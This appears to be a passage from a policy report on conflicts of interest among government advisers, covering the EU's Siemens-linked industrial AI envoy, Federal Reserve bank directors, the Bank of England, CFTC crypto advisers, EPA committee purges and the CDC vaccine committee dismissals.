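The Commission said it had thoroughly assessed Snabe's appointment in advance to ensure that there was no conflict of interest. A spokesman, Balázs Ujvári, also mentioned specific safeguards on 4 June but gave no details. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026), the safeguards were meant to limit the risks after Snabe left the Commission and could return to industry. They would not address the main concern, which is that he was still chairing Siemens while he advised the Commission.

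The next day Ujvári promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but declined to describe them, citing data protection. He also said that Snabe would work only on innovation, not on legislation or regulation (Cuomo 2026, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special*). This limit was sensible but not very consistent with the Commission's own description of the job two days earlier, which included advice on how innovation and EU law should fit together.

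Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the envoy's mandate, the selection procedure, his declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment. They also asked about recusals. Another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the envoy was "there for the other side", meaning innovation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). In August the Commission told the members that it could not release documents from the assessment because of privacy concerns (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*).

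The privacy argument is weak. The Commission publishes declarations from the AI Act's scientific panel and from the personal-capacity members of its expert groups, many of whom have far less access to its president. Some details of the assessment, such as information about relatives, may deserve protection, but officials could remove them and still publish the safeguards. Even the White House published the waivers that let David Sacks keep his remaining investments, though it did not disclose their value.

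The Commission's better argument was that the envoy's advice would be public, so anyone could check his report for recommendations that favoured Siemens. This helps guard against a badly slanted report. It does much less about advice he gave in private, and readers who do not know all his interests cannot easily tell which recommendations to examine.

Recusal could not have solved the problem either, because Snabe had to write about industrial AI as a whole, and almost every part of the subject could affect Siemens. A drug committee member, by contrast, can leave the room when the committee discusses one company's product. The Commission could have avoided the problem by giving Snabe a narrower subject, by asking him to step down as chairman during his term, or by openly appointing him to represent industry alongside advisers with other interests.

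### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the report

The four groups received no reply to their letter and complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. On 10 September she opened an inquiry, at that stage into the Commission's failure to answer, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). She gave the Commission until 29 September to respond, according to a Turkish news report, *AB Ombudsmanlığı yapay zeka özel temsilcisi atamasını incelemeye aldı*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the appointment "undoubtedly" broke the Commission's ethics rules, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026).

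By November the inquiry had extended to the appointment of Siemens' chair as AI envoy. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) covers the Staff Regulations and the Commission's rules on special advisers. According to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, Ombudsman Anjinho would examine whether the Commission had properly identified, assessed and managed any actual or potential conflict of interest. Her staff would study the Commission's documents and might meet its officials.

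The rules for special advisers require each Commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with the adviser's outside activities. Staff rules that also apply to special advisers forbid them to handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Snabe plainly had a conflict under the definition the Commission uses for its expert groups, which includes interests that people may reasonably see as compromising. Whether the Commission broke the rules for special advisers is less certain than Vranken suggests, because the safeguards, which the public has not seen, might matter. The Ombudsman will be able to judge this better than anyone else outside the Commission.

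The Ombudsman's office had criticised a similar appointment before Anjinho's inquiry. Bertuzzi recalls that in 2015 the office found the Commission had failed to address concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president. In 2024 a backlash ended von der Leyen's attempt to make Markus Pieper, a politician from her own party, the Commission's envoy for small businesses.

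Snabe delivered his recommendations in the autumn of 2026, although the Commission had planned the report for March 2027. According to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*, he proposed ten initiatives and named simpler rules as one of four ways to speed up progress, alongside easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reported that he also wanted Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent, and called for a European chip design centre and common rules for autonomous vehicles.

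Several of these ideas could help companies he has ties to. Bloom Energy sells power equipment for data centres, and Siemens sells software for designing chips. That does not show the advice is biased, since the Commission already wanted more computing capacity and an adviser with no investments might well have said the same. The call for simpler rules is more awkward for the Commission, which had said he would stay out of regulation. He then recommended regulatory changes in a field where his company had just lobbied for some.

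Snabe denied having a conflict of interest and said he knew how to keep his responsibilities separate, according to cash.ch's *KI-Sonderbeauftragte der EU-Kommission will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen*. The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open when Snabe delivered the recommendations. The Commission plans to review progress on them in March 2027, the month his term ends. If the Ombudsman finds fault, removing Snabe may no longer matter much, because the Commission already has his advice.

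### The argument for executives

Executives have unpublished information that governments need, such as which data centres a company is likely to build and which supplies are running short. The Commission said that Snabe had experience it could not readily find among its own staff, which is believable. Chief executives can also commit their companies, so if the government wants AI developers to follow voluntary guidance, it helps to have the heads of those developers agree to it first. Their main interest is also obvious. Zuckerberg's role at Meta is widely known, while a professor's consulting contract with the company might be disclosed only on a confidential form.

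Governments can get much of the knowledge without appointing a company's top executive. Earlier presidential councils included companies' research chiefs, who probably knew more about the technology and usually had less money at stake. A government can also call executives as witnesses, question them in public and then let others write the advice. The Commission had access to Siemens without such an appointment. The company belongs to European Tech Creators, a lobby group that has already met von der Leyen and plans to do so at least once a quarter, according to Antena 3.

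Winning companies' cooperation also has a drawback, because they agree most readily to things they already do. That may be acceptable when a government has no power to demand more. But when it is deciding whether to legislate, advice that every major company can accept may mainly describe the rules that would burden them least.

The best of the three arguments is that it is clear whom an executive speaks for, but this holds only if the public body treats the executive as a representative. The Commission presented Snabe as an expert and said he had no conflict, so it gave up most of the benefit of that openness. A council also needs members with opposing interests. Nvidia and AMD compete for customers, yet both would probably welcome easier exports and more public money for computing. A council that includes both chief executives still needs someone who would lose from those policies, or at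 least not profit from them.

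## Bankers on the boards and committees of financial regulators

Financial regulators often keep seats for industry members and limit what those members may do. The US Federal Reserve has done this the longest. The stakes are also highest there, because bankers help govern parts of the institution that supervises their banks.

The Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington, 12 regional Reserve Banks and a committee that sets monetary policy. Commercial banks that belong to the system, called member banks, hold stock in their regional Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank's staff supervise many of these member banks on the Board's behalf. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors in three classes.

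| Class | Who chooses the three directors | Whom they represent | Can a banker serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | Yes, and most are bankers |
| B | Member banks | The public | No, but a director may own bank shares |
| C | Board of Governors | The public | No, and a director may not own bank shares |

These directors have more power than the members of an advisory committee. They approve the Reserve Bank's budget and oversee its management. Every two weeks they also vote on the interest rate it charges banks for loans, and the Board must approve the rate they choose. Section 208 applies to the directors, but the Office of Government Ethics has exempted them when they deal with monetary policy, set loan rates or approve loans to healthy banks. Without those exemptions, many directors could not do the job Congress gave them. The Fed therefore relies heavily on its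 own limits on what directors may do.

### Stephen Friedman's Goldman Sachs shares

Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, became a Class C director and chair of the New York Fed in January 2008. He still sat on Goldman's board and owned its shares. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank outside the Fed's supervision. On 21 September 2008, Goldman became a bank holding company, which made Friedman ineligible to be a Class C director.

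According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), which describes the case without naming Friedman, the New York Fed asked the Board of Governors for a waiver in October without consulting its full board of directors. It already had one vacancy and did not want to look for a new chair during a crisis. By late November its president was about to leave for the Treasury, and Friedman was due to lead the search for a successor. The Board granted a one-year waiver on 21 January 2009. While the request was pending, Friedman had acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, which neither the New York Fed nor the Board knew about. He resigned on 7 May.

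There was a reasonable case for a short waiver, since Friedman had not caused the problem and the New York Fed was losing its president. But the Board could have made the waiver conditional on his buying no more shares. A director of the Minneapolis Fed held less than $100,000 of shares in Merrill Lynch, which a bank holding company had bought. He also received a waiver but sold his shares anyway.

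The Reserve Banks did not require directors to list their investments. Class C directors only certified each year that they held no prohibited shares. Fed officials told GAO that directors were performing a civic duty and that the Fed did not want to burden them. An FDA adviser who votes on a single drug must disclose far more. The Board has since given directors in Friedman's position 60 days to sell or resign, and they must stay out of all board work in the meantime.

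### Jamie Dimon and the emergency loans

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was a Class A director of the New York Fed during the crisis. His bank borrowed from several of the Fed's emergency programmes and was one of two clearing banks that handled transactions for them. In March 2008 the Fed also provided $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy the investment bank Bear Stearns, as HousingWire noted.

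Dimon was one of at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, whom GAO identified as having ties to institutions that used the programmes. Fifteen of them were or had been Class A directors. But GAO found no evidence that the boards had helped to authorise the programmes, set their terms or approve borrowers. Directors' institutions borrowed on the same terms as others. Judging by board minutes, directors appear to have discussed the programmes only after the Fed had announced them.

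American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* reports that Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, stressed that GAO had found no special treatment. In *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest* (2011), Senator Bernie Sanders, whose amendment had required the audit, emphasised the "enormous conflicts of interest". Both could be right, since a conflict of interest need not lead to favouritism.

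Minutes are also a poor guide to what happens outside meetings. The New York Fed consulted General Electric, whose chief executive was then a Class B director, while designing a programme for commercial paper, a type of short-term company debt. New York Fed officials argued that a director who gives information as head of a company is not taking part "personally and substantially" under section 208. They also consulted companies that had no director on the board, which supports their account. But the distinction is hard to enforce when the same person may talk to the same staff in both roles. In another case, a former director whose company was negotiating with the New York Fed called several staff members he knew. The New York Fed now records contacts involving directors in a memo to the head of its audit committee.

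The case of Lehman Brothers shows why recusal may not be enough. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, was a Class B director of the New York Fed and therefore officially represented the public. As Lehman weakened in 2008, New York Fed officials feared that his recusal might not remove the appearance of a conflict, and that his public resignation might frighten the markets and speed up the firm's collapse. He resigned shortly before Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

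Dimon faced renewed criticism in May 2012, when JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on trades run from London. Elizabeth Warren, then a candidate for the Senate, called on him to leave the New York Fed's board while regulators examined the bank. He stayed until his term ended that December.

### What bankers may no longer do

By 2012 Dimon could no longer vote on who should be president of his Reserve Bank. The president oversees the staff who supervise banks and helps to set national interest rates. All nine directors had a vote until July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, restricted it to Class B and Class C directors.

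The change was useful but incomplete, because member banks still elect the Class B directors, who make up half of the remaining voters. The whole board, including the bankers who cannot vote on hiring the president, also still appraises the president's performance, according to the New York Fed's *Board of Directors*. The Board of Governors limits the banks' influence by approving each president's appointment. Some people GAO interviewed wanted the Governors to choose the Class B directors too, but others thought this would give Washington too much power over the regions.

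Other limits apply to supervision itself. The Federal Reserve's *Are the Reserve Banks' boards of directors involved in banking supervision matters?* lists the main ones:

- No director may receive confidential supervisory information.
- Reserve Banks may not consult directors about examination ratings, possible enforcement actions or banks' applications.
- Class A directors may not help to choose senior supervisors or set their pay.

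At the New York Fed, Class A directors also have no say in the supervision group's budget and cannot form a majority on the audit or nominating committees. If an institution with ties to a director applies for approval, for example of a merger, the Board of Governors decides instead of the Reserve Bank.

GAO reviewed this separation in 2011 and was fairly positive about it. Its survey, interviews and reading of minutes suggested that directors had little contact with supervisors and no part in decisions about particular banks. But eight of the 12 Reserve Banks had not written the limits into their bylaws, and only New York had a formal process for requesting waivers. GAO recommended that all 12 fix both problems and disclose waivers where appropriate. GAO relied largely on evidence from the Reserve Banks and their directors, and did not test whether examiners were more lenient with directors'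 banks.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while its chief executive, Greg Becker, was a director of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised it. The Federal Reserve reviewed the failure that April and found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. In its main findings, it blamed the bank's management, weaker rules and a less assertive approach to supervision, not Becker's seat. This fits the view that the separation between directors and supervision worked, although an examiner's reluctance to confront a director would be hard to detect in such a review.

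Other financial bodies set different limits when GAO compared them in 2011. Directors of Australia's central bank could take part in monetary policy despite their declared interests, but could not work for a private financial company in Australia. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves, kept industry members on its board but required public members to outnumber them. A rule about how many industry members a board can have is easier to check than a rule about information, because anyone can count the members.

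### Charlotte Hogg and the Bank of England

Limits on what people with industry ties may do are of little use if the institution does not know about those ties. Charlotte Hogg joined the Bank of England, which supervises British banks, as chief operating officer in July 2013 and became a deputy governor on 1 March 2017. She had not declared on the Bank's forms that her brother was director of group strategy at Barclays.

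Hogg herself disclosed her brother's job in a questionnaire for the House of Commons Treasury Committee. At the committee's hearing on 28 February, she said she had always declared all her potential conflicts to the Bank, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Tyrie welcomes Bank of England deputy's resignation after 'serious breach'* (2017). But Sharecast's *Bank of England deputy governor Charlotte Hogg resigns* reported that she had been in breach of the Bank's rules from the day she joined until 2 March 2017. She had also helped to draft the code of conduct, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

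The committee saw no sign that Hogg had deliberately hidden the tie or that anyone had profited, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of England's Deputy Governor Charlotte Hogg resigns*. It did not think failing to declare a sibling's job at a bank was necessarily serious. But she had failed to comply for nearly four years, despite many reminders, and held one of the Bank's most senior posts. The Bank's governing body refused her first offer to resign. In a letter dated 13 March, Hogg (2017) called the omission "an honest mistake" and insisted on resigning.

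If Hogg had declared her brother's tie to Barclays in 2013, the Bank of England could probably have managed the conflict by keeping her away from decisions about Barclays. The Bank responded to the case by changing its reporting lines to protect the oversight of its code, compliance and discipline. A good form would have asked about siblings directly. The family questions on the forms for the EU's AI panel, the FDA's meetings and the UK's medicines committees would generally not cover a brother who lived elsewhere, unless the adviser mentioned him under a catch-all question.

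The Bank's policy committees also have external members. One of these committees, the Financial Policy Committee, watches for risks to the whole financial system. Under the Bank of England Act, the Chancellor must consider whether a person's interests could substantially affect the functions they could properly carry out before appointing them as an external member of this committee. This resembles the Fed's approach because the Chancellor considers what a member could still do despite a conflict. Members must also disclose any interest they have in business before the committee.

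### Crypto executives at the CFTC

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has given industry a large role with fewer limits. In January 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, renamed its Technology Advisory Committee the Innovation Advisory Committee. The 35 members he announced in February included Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and Shayne Coplan and Tarek Mansour, who run the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out depending on the result of an event, such as an election or football match.

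The CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee adopts its recommendations by majority vote. The *Amended Charter of the Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026) allows members to be representatives, special government employees or regular officials. Registered lobbyists cannot serve as special government employees, and section 208 does not cover representatives. However, the charter provides for members to receive appropriate training, such as ethics training, which GAO had long wanted for representatives.

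The executives are presumably representatives, although Markets Media's *CFTC Names Innovation Advisory Committee Members* (2026) lists only their names and job titles. It labels the two professors, Harry Crane and Carla Reyes, "Representative" but does not specify whom they represent. In 2020, by contrast, CFTC minutes listed Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, as a special government employee. If the new label describes the professors' legal status, section 208 may not cover any of the committee's outside members. Two decades ago, GAO criticised other agencies for labelling scientists as representatives.

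The main criticism comes from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Schiffrin (2026), in *Crypto Companies and Prediction Markets are Advising the CFTC*, counted 16 members from crypto, five from prediction markets and 12 from the rest of the financial industry. None represented a public interest group, although the charter says the committee will include such members. Schiffrin argues that this breaks the legal requirement for fair balance. The argument is strong, but the committee's two professors might help the CFTC in court, since the policing commission that lost its case in 2020 had no members from outside law enforcement. The charter allows 40 members, so Selig could also add five who represent customers.

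Several members' companies had business pending before the agency when Selig chose them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026). The previous acting chairman, Caroline Pham, had pressed staff to speed up their review of applications from Polymarket and the crypto exchange Gemini after some companies appealed to her office directly. Selig was the only commissioner because the other four seats were empty, so he could choose the advisers and adopt their advice without persuading a colleague.

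Schiffrin also lists decisions that favoured the industry, such as approving a bitcoin contract with no expiry date and proposing rules that would let prediction markets keep offering sports contracts. These decisions are weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the CFTC made them before the committee first met on 20 August 2026. Members may have lobbied Selig privately, but he may equally have agreed with them already and picked advisers who shared his views. In that case the committee would mainly make his policies look as though experts supported them.

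Selig argues that the committee brings together "participants from every corner of the marketplace" and helps the agency keep its rules realistic. Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, told Bloomberg Government that Selig could now draw on the expertise of leading chief executives. The agency needs to understand new products, and established exchanges such as CME may disagree with crypto companies about how to regulate these products. The committee meets in public, and the agency publishes transcripts. But the membership leaves out most people who might lose money on these products, and they are often best placed to explain what goes wrong.

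At the committee's first meeting, Selig said that if Congress did not pass a pending bill on crypto markets, he would have staff quickly propose rules under existing powers, according to Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026) reported that the agency's Innovation Task Force was already due to work with the committee on a framework for crypto, AI and prediction markets. Many members therefore have a direct interest in the policies they advise on.

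### What a smaller regulator could copy

The Fed can separate bankers from supervision because it is large. It has supervisors who do not report to the directors, a Board in Washington that can take over sensitive applications, and six directors per Reserve Bank who do not represent banks. In a small agency, the official who runs the advisory committee may also be drafting the rules and handling a member's licence application, so barring that member from discussing the supervision budget would achieve little.

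Some of the Fed's limits would still work in a small agency. The agency could deny industry members confidential information about competitors, bar them from taking part in appointments, log their calls to staff and cap their share of the seats. It could also ask another public body to review applications from members' companies, although that body would need enough expertise to do more than approve the agency's draft.

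Restricting what members may work on is least useful when a committee's only job is to advise on industry-wide rules, as is largely the case at the CFTC. A Reserve Bank can keep a banker out of supervision and still learn from him about the local economy. But if the CFTC kept crypto executives out of every discussion that affected crypto companies, the executives would have little left to do. An agency in that position would do better to call them as witnesses, or to appoint enough members with opposing interests to outvote them.

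## Removing members, or whole panels, in the name of independence

A regulator that objects to its advisers' ties can restrict what they work on or replace them. Replacing them is easy in the United States. Under federal regulations, members of an advisory committee "serve at the pleasure" of the official who appointed them, unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise. The official does not have to show misconduct or a conflict of interest. At the FDA, according to GAO, the health secretary or the commissioner can remove a standing member before a four-year term ends.

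The law restricts the choice of successors more than it restricts dismissals. *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (Tatel, 2020), an appeals court opinion, describes the membership rules for two committees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The clean air committee must have seven members, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. For the pesticide panel, the EPA's administrator must choose seven people from a list of 12 nominees, six from the National Institutes of Health and six from the National Science Foundation. The law also requires the EPA to explain any important difference between the clean air committee's advice and certain rules the agency proposes, so an administrator who fills that committee with people who agree with him has less to explain.

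### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

Before 2017, the EPA let scientists who held its research grants serve on its committees if they stayed out of matters concerning their own grants. On 31 October 2017, Administrator Scott Pruitt issued a directive that barred anyone from serving while receiving an EPA grant as a lead or co-investigator, or while in a position to gain substantially and directly from one.

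Pruitt's stated reason was that advisers should be financially independent of the agency. According to EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), members of three committees had received more than $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving. The concern is reasonable, because a scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money may hesitate to tell the agency that its science is poor. But the $77 million was research funding, not personal income. The directive was also inconsistent, because it exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that received EPA grants, although they too can depend on the agency's money.

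Employees of companies that the EPA regulates also remained eligible under the ban, subject to the ordinary conflict rules and exemptions. A chemical company's toxicologist could therefore advise on an industry-wide standard, provided any shares she held were within the exempt limits, but a university toxicologist with an EPA grant, even on an unrelated subject, could not join the committee.

According to the scientists who later sued, the EPA emailed members to ask whether they held grants and quickly removed those who said they did. One of them, Robyn Wilson, lost her seat on the Science Advisory Board, according to the trial court's opinion (Caselaw Access Project). Courthouse News reported that another member of that board lost his seat after refusing to give up a water-quality research grant. University associations had warned Pruitt, in COGR's *EPA Advisory Boards and Committees* (2017),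 that the directive would remove the country's most proficient experts.

GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) measured the change in membership over about 15 months. On the Science Advisory Board, the number of academics fell from 36 of 47 members (77 per cent) to 22 of 44 (50 per cent). Over a similar period after the change of president in 2009, their share had barely changed. The drop was larger on the Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on the EPA's research.

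| Members' affiliation, Board of Scientific Counselors | 19 January 2017 | 31 March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 11 | 3 |
| Government | 3 | 6 |
| Industry | 1 | 3 |
| Consultancy | 0 | 1 |
| Non-government organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 15 |

These figures do not separate members who left because of the ban from those whose terms had ended. The EPA told GAO that five members of this board had reached a six-year limit and another had resigned. It also said it had intentionally cut the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board, because 77 per cent was too much for one group and the law requires balance. This reason differs from the one Pruitt gave in 2017, independence from the agency, since an academic with no EPA grant is as independent as a consultant. The EPA was also treating academics as a single interest group, although university scientists often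 disagree and have no common employer to protect.

GAO also found weaknesses in the ordinary checks. For 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, the files lacked the staff's reasons for proposing those members. Ethics officials had not signed off on 17 of 74 disclosure forms from several EPA committees. OGE had found similar lapses in the EPA's paperwork for 2015, so the problem did not begin with Pruitt. Still, an agency mainly worried about conflicts of interest could have started by reviewing the forms it already collected.

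### The 2020 rulings

Scientists and campaign groups challenged the directive in three federal courts. The EPA argued that judges could not review it, because choosing advisers was up to the agency. Trial courts in Washington and Massachusetts agreed, but appeals courts reversed both decisions in 2020, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates*.

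In the Washington case, Tatel relied on the same regulations that let officials dismiss advisers at will. Those regulations also require an ethics review of members' interests, and the court used that requirement as a standard for judging the agency's conduct.

The scientists argued that the EPA could not depart from OGE's ethics standards, but the court held that departing from them did not by itself make the EPA's rule unlawful, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). The scientists won on another ground, because the EPA had not explained why it abandoned its earlier conclusion that grant holders could give objective advice on matters unrelated to their grants. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can reject an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not given adequate reasons.

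The EPA also had not considered how the ban might affect its legal duty to base decisions on good science. E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'* quotes the judge's point that grant holders had already won a competition for funding run by the EPA, so the ban might exclude the best candidates. He did not decide whether the ban had reduced the supply of experts. The court might have upheld a similar ban if the EPA had given better reasons for it.

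A federal court in New York ruled against the EPA in February 2020. On 15 April it struck down the ban and called the agency's failings "serious", according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. The EPA (2020) chose not to appeal and accepted that a blanket ban on grant holders who serve as special government employees would have to be an ethics regulation agreed with OGE. But the plaintiffs and the court accepted that the EPA did not have to reopen any committee's membership, so the committees stayed as they were.

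### Two more dismissals at the EPA

On 31 March 2021, Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed all 49 members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee (Reilly, 2021, *Decks cleared*). The EPA (2021) said the previous administration's actions had made it harder to recruit and keep members. E&E News reported that both panels had gained more members with industry ties and with views outside the scientific mainstream.

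Regan's justification, unlike Pruitt's, concerned how the EPA had selected the panels rather than what individual members earned or owned. The complaint was fair, since the courts had rejected the ban on grant holders, but it was a reason to recruit again and did not show that any of the 49 had a conflict of interest. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Michael Regan on Science Advisory Boards* (2021) contrasted the dismissal of more than 40 advisers with an earlier dispute in which the EPA had only declined to renew some members' terms. During that dispute, critics said they feared the agency would appoint "advocates for specific policies".

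In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the same two panels, a day before the Senate confirmed a new EPA administrator. The agency again called it a "reset", according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. Now that two administrations have dismissed their predecessors' advisers, scientists considering a seat have to assume it may last only until the next election.

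### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge, so its votes have more immediate effects than most advice.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, on 9 June 2025, as KFF's *Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* reported. He cited "persistent conflicts of interest" and called the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. The dismissed members replied that it had been among the strictest and most transparent federal committees.

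Kennedy had also said that 97 per cent of the committee's members had conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) says he cited a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine, but Think Global Health traces the figure to a 2009 audit that found omissions on disclosure forms from all of the CDC's advisory bodies. Neither the report nor the audit could show how many members had conflicts in 2025, and an omission on a form does not prove a conflict.

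Kanter and colleagues studied 99 voting meetings of the CDC's committee between 2000 and 2024. They combined attendance lists with a government database of members' disclosures to calculate the share of voting attendees at each meeting who had reported a financial tie to the company concerned or a competitor. The share fell from 42.8 per cent in 2000 to 5.0 per cent in 2024. The table gives averages for three periods.

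| Attendees of the CDC committee with a reported tie | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

In the latest period, meetings had about 14 voting attendees, so 6.2 per cent is less than one person per meeting. Most of the ties were research support rather than personal income. Members were also supposed to stay out of discussions and votes on any product for which they had a current conflict.

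The study relies on what members reported, so it would miss any tie they hid. Other errors probably inflate the recent figures, because the database includes past relationships and the CDC may have widened its definition of a conflict over time.

The study found that only 1.9 per cent of attendees at the FDA's own vaccine committee had a conflict in 2016–2024, but that figure includes only those with waivers. The recusal rate was 8.1 per cent, so the low figure partly reflects the FDA's success in keeping people with conflicts out of meetings and does not mean that its experts had few ties.

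Peter Lurie, one of the three researchers, heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which has pressed the FDA to disclose more about its advisers' conflicts. He said Kennedy was right that conflicts are an important issue but wrong that they were common on these committees, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. The evidence supports him. Kennedy could have removed the members with ties or tightened the recusal rules without dismissing everyone. His "rubber stamp" complaint was about the committee's opinions, which are covered by the legal requirement of fair balance. That requirement applied to his own appointees too.

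### The ruling on Kennedy's appointees

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new committee as part of a wider lawsuit over vaccine policy. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy, in Boston, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments because they probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He also suspended the new committee's votes, according to the academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

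The judge's reasons concerned expertise and procedure rather than the new members' finances. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) quotes him as writing that, of the 15 people then on the committee, "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines". The committee's charter requires members to know about immunisation or vaccine research. Kennedy had also replaced all 17 members in roughly two days, without the usual outreach or vetting, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which strongly supported the ruling.

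This was a bold use of the balance requirement, which courts have rarely enforced. Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, objected that the judge was not qualified to assess the members' expertise, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender's publisher, Children's Health Defense, has asked to join the case. Levi's objection has some force when a judge must choose between two respectable experts, but less when the charter lists the required knowledge and more than half of the members appear to lack it.

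The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments, not the rulings on the votes or the childhood vaccine schedule. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeals judges doubted the order. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government's lawyer said the order prevented Kennedy from rebuilding the committee, because the plaintiffs could challenge any new members too.

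The ruling protected the standard for choosing members, but the committee last met in December 2025. By the autumn of 2026 the CDC was seeking nominations, but Kennedy had not seated any replacements, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. This has already cost some patients money. A 63-year-old man with asthma had to pay $40 for a new Moderna flu vaccine, which the FDA approved in August 2026, because his insurer wanted the committee to recommend it first. If the committee does not recommend the vaccine until January 2027, some health plans may not have to cover it until January 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

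### FDA expert panels

An agency can also keep a committee but bypass it. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines without a vote of its vaccine committee. The government argued in court that the committee was purely advisory. Murphy disagreed that this made consulting it optional, because several federal laws tie insurance and other benefits to the committee's recommendations.

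The FDA's advisory committees rarely have that protection, and its new expert panels give it another source of advice. If these panels fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as FDA officials told GAO, the Act does not require the FDA to balance a panel's membership, announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes, or guard against undue influence by the official who chose the panel. The FDA can do these things voluntarily, but an outsider cannot use the Act to force it to.

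The conflict rules depend on how the FDA engages each panellist. Section 208 applies to anyone it appoints as a special government employee, whether or not the Act covers the panel. The need-based waiver is available only for committees under the Act, so the FDA could not use it for other panels. Section 208 does not cover a panellist who comes as an outside speaker. The FDA's duty to publish waivers applies to advisory committees, so it would not help the public learn about a speaker's ties.

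The officials' legal position is plausible when each expert at a meeting speaks individually. It would be much harder to defend if a panel voted or agreed on joint recommendations, whatever the FDA called the panel. GAO did not review the panels in its 2026 report. A study of them would need records of who proposed each member, what ties each member declared and whether anyone with a different view was invited.

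### Protecting trust or controlling the advice

Strict rules can protect trust even when an adviser's judgment is sound, because people who cannot check a vaccine recommendation themselves may reasonably trust it less if it comes from someone the manufacturer pays. But strict rules also exclude people with expertise, and the American Action Forum says governments must weigh that loss against the benefit of removing conflicts.

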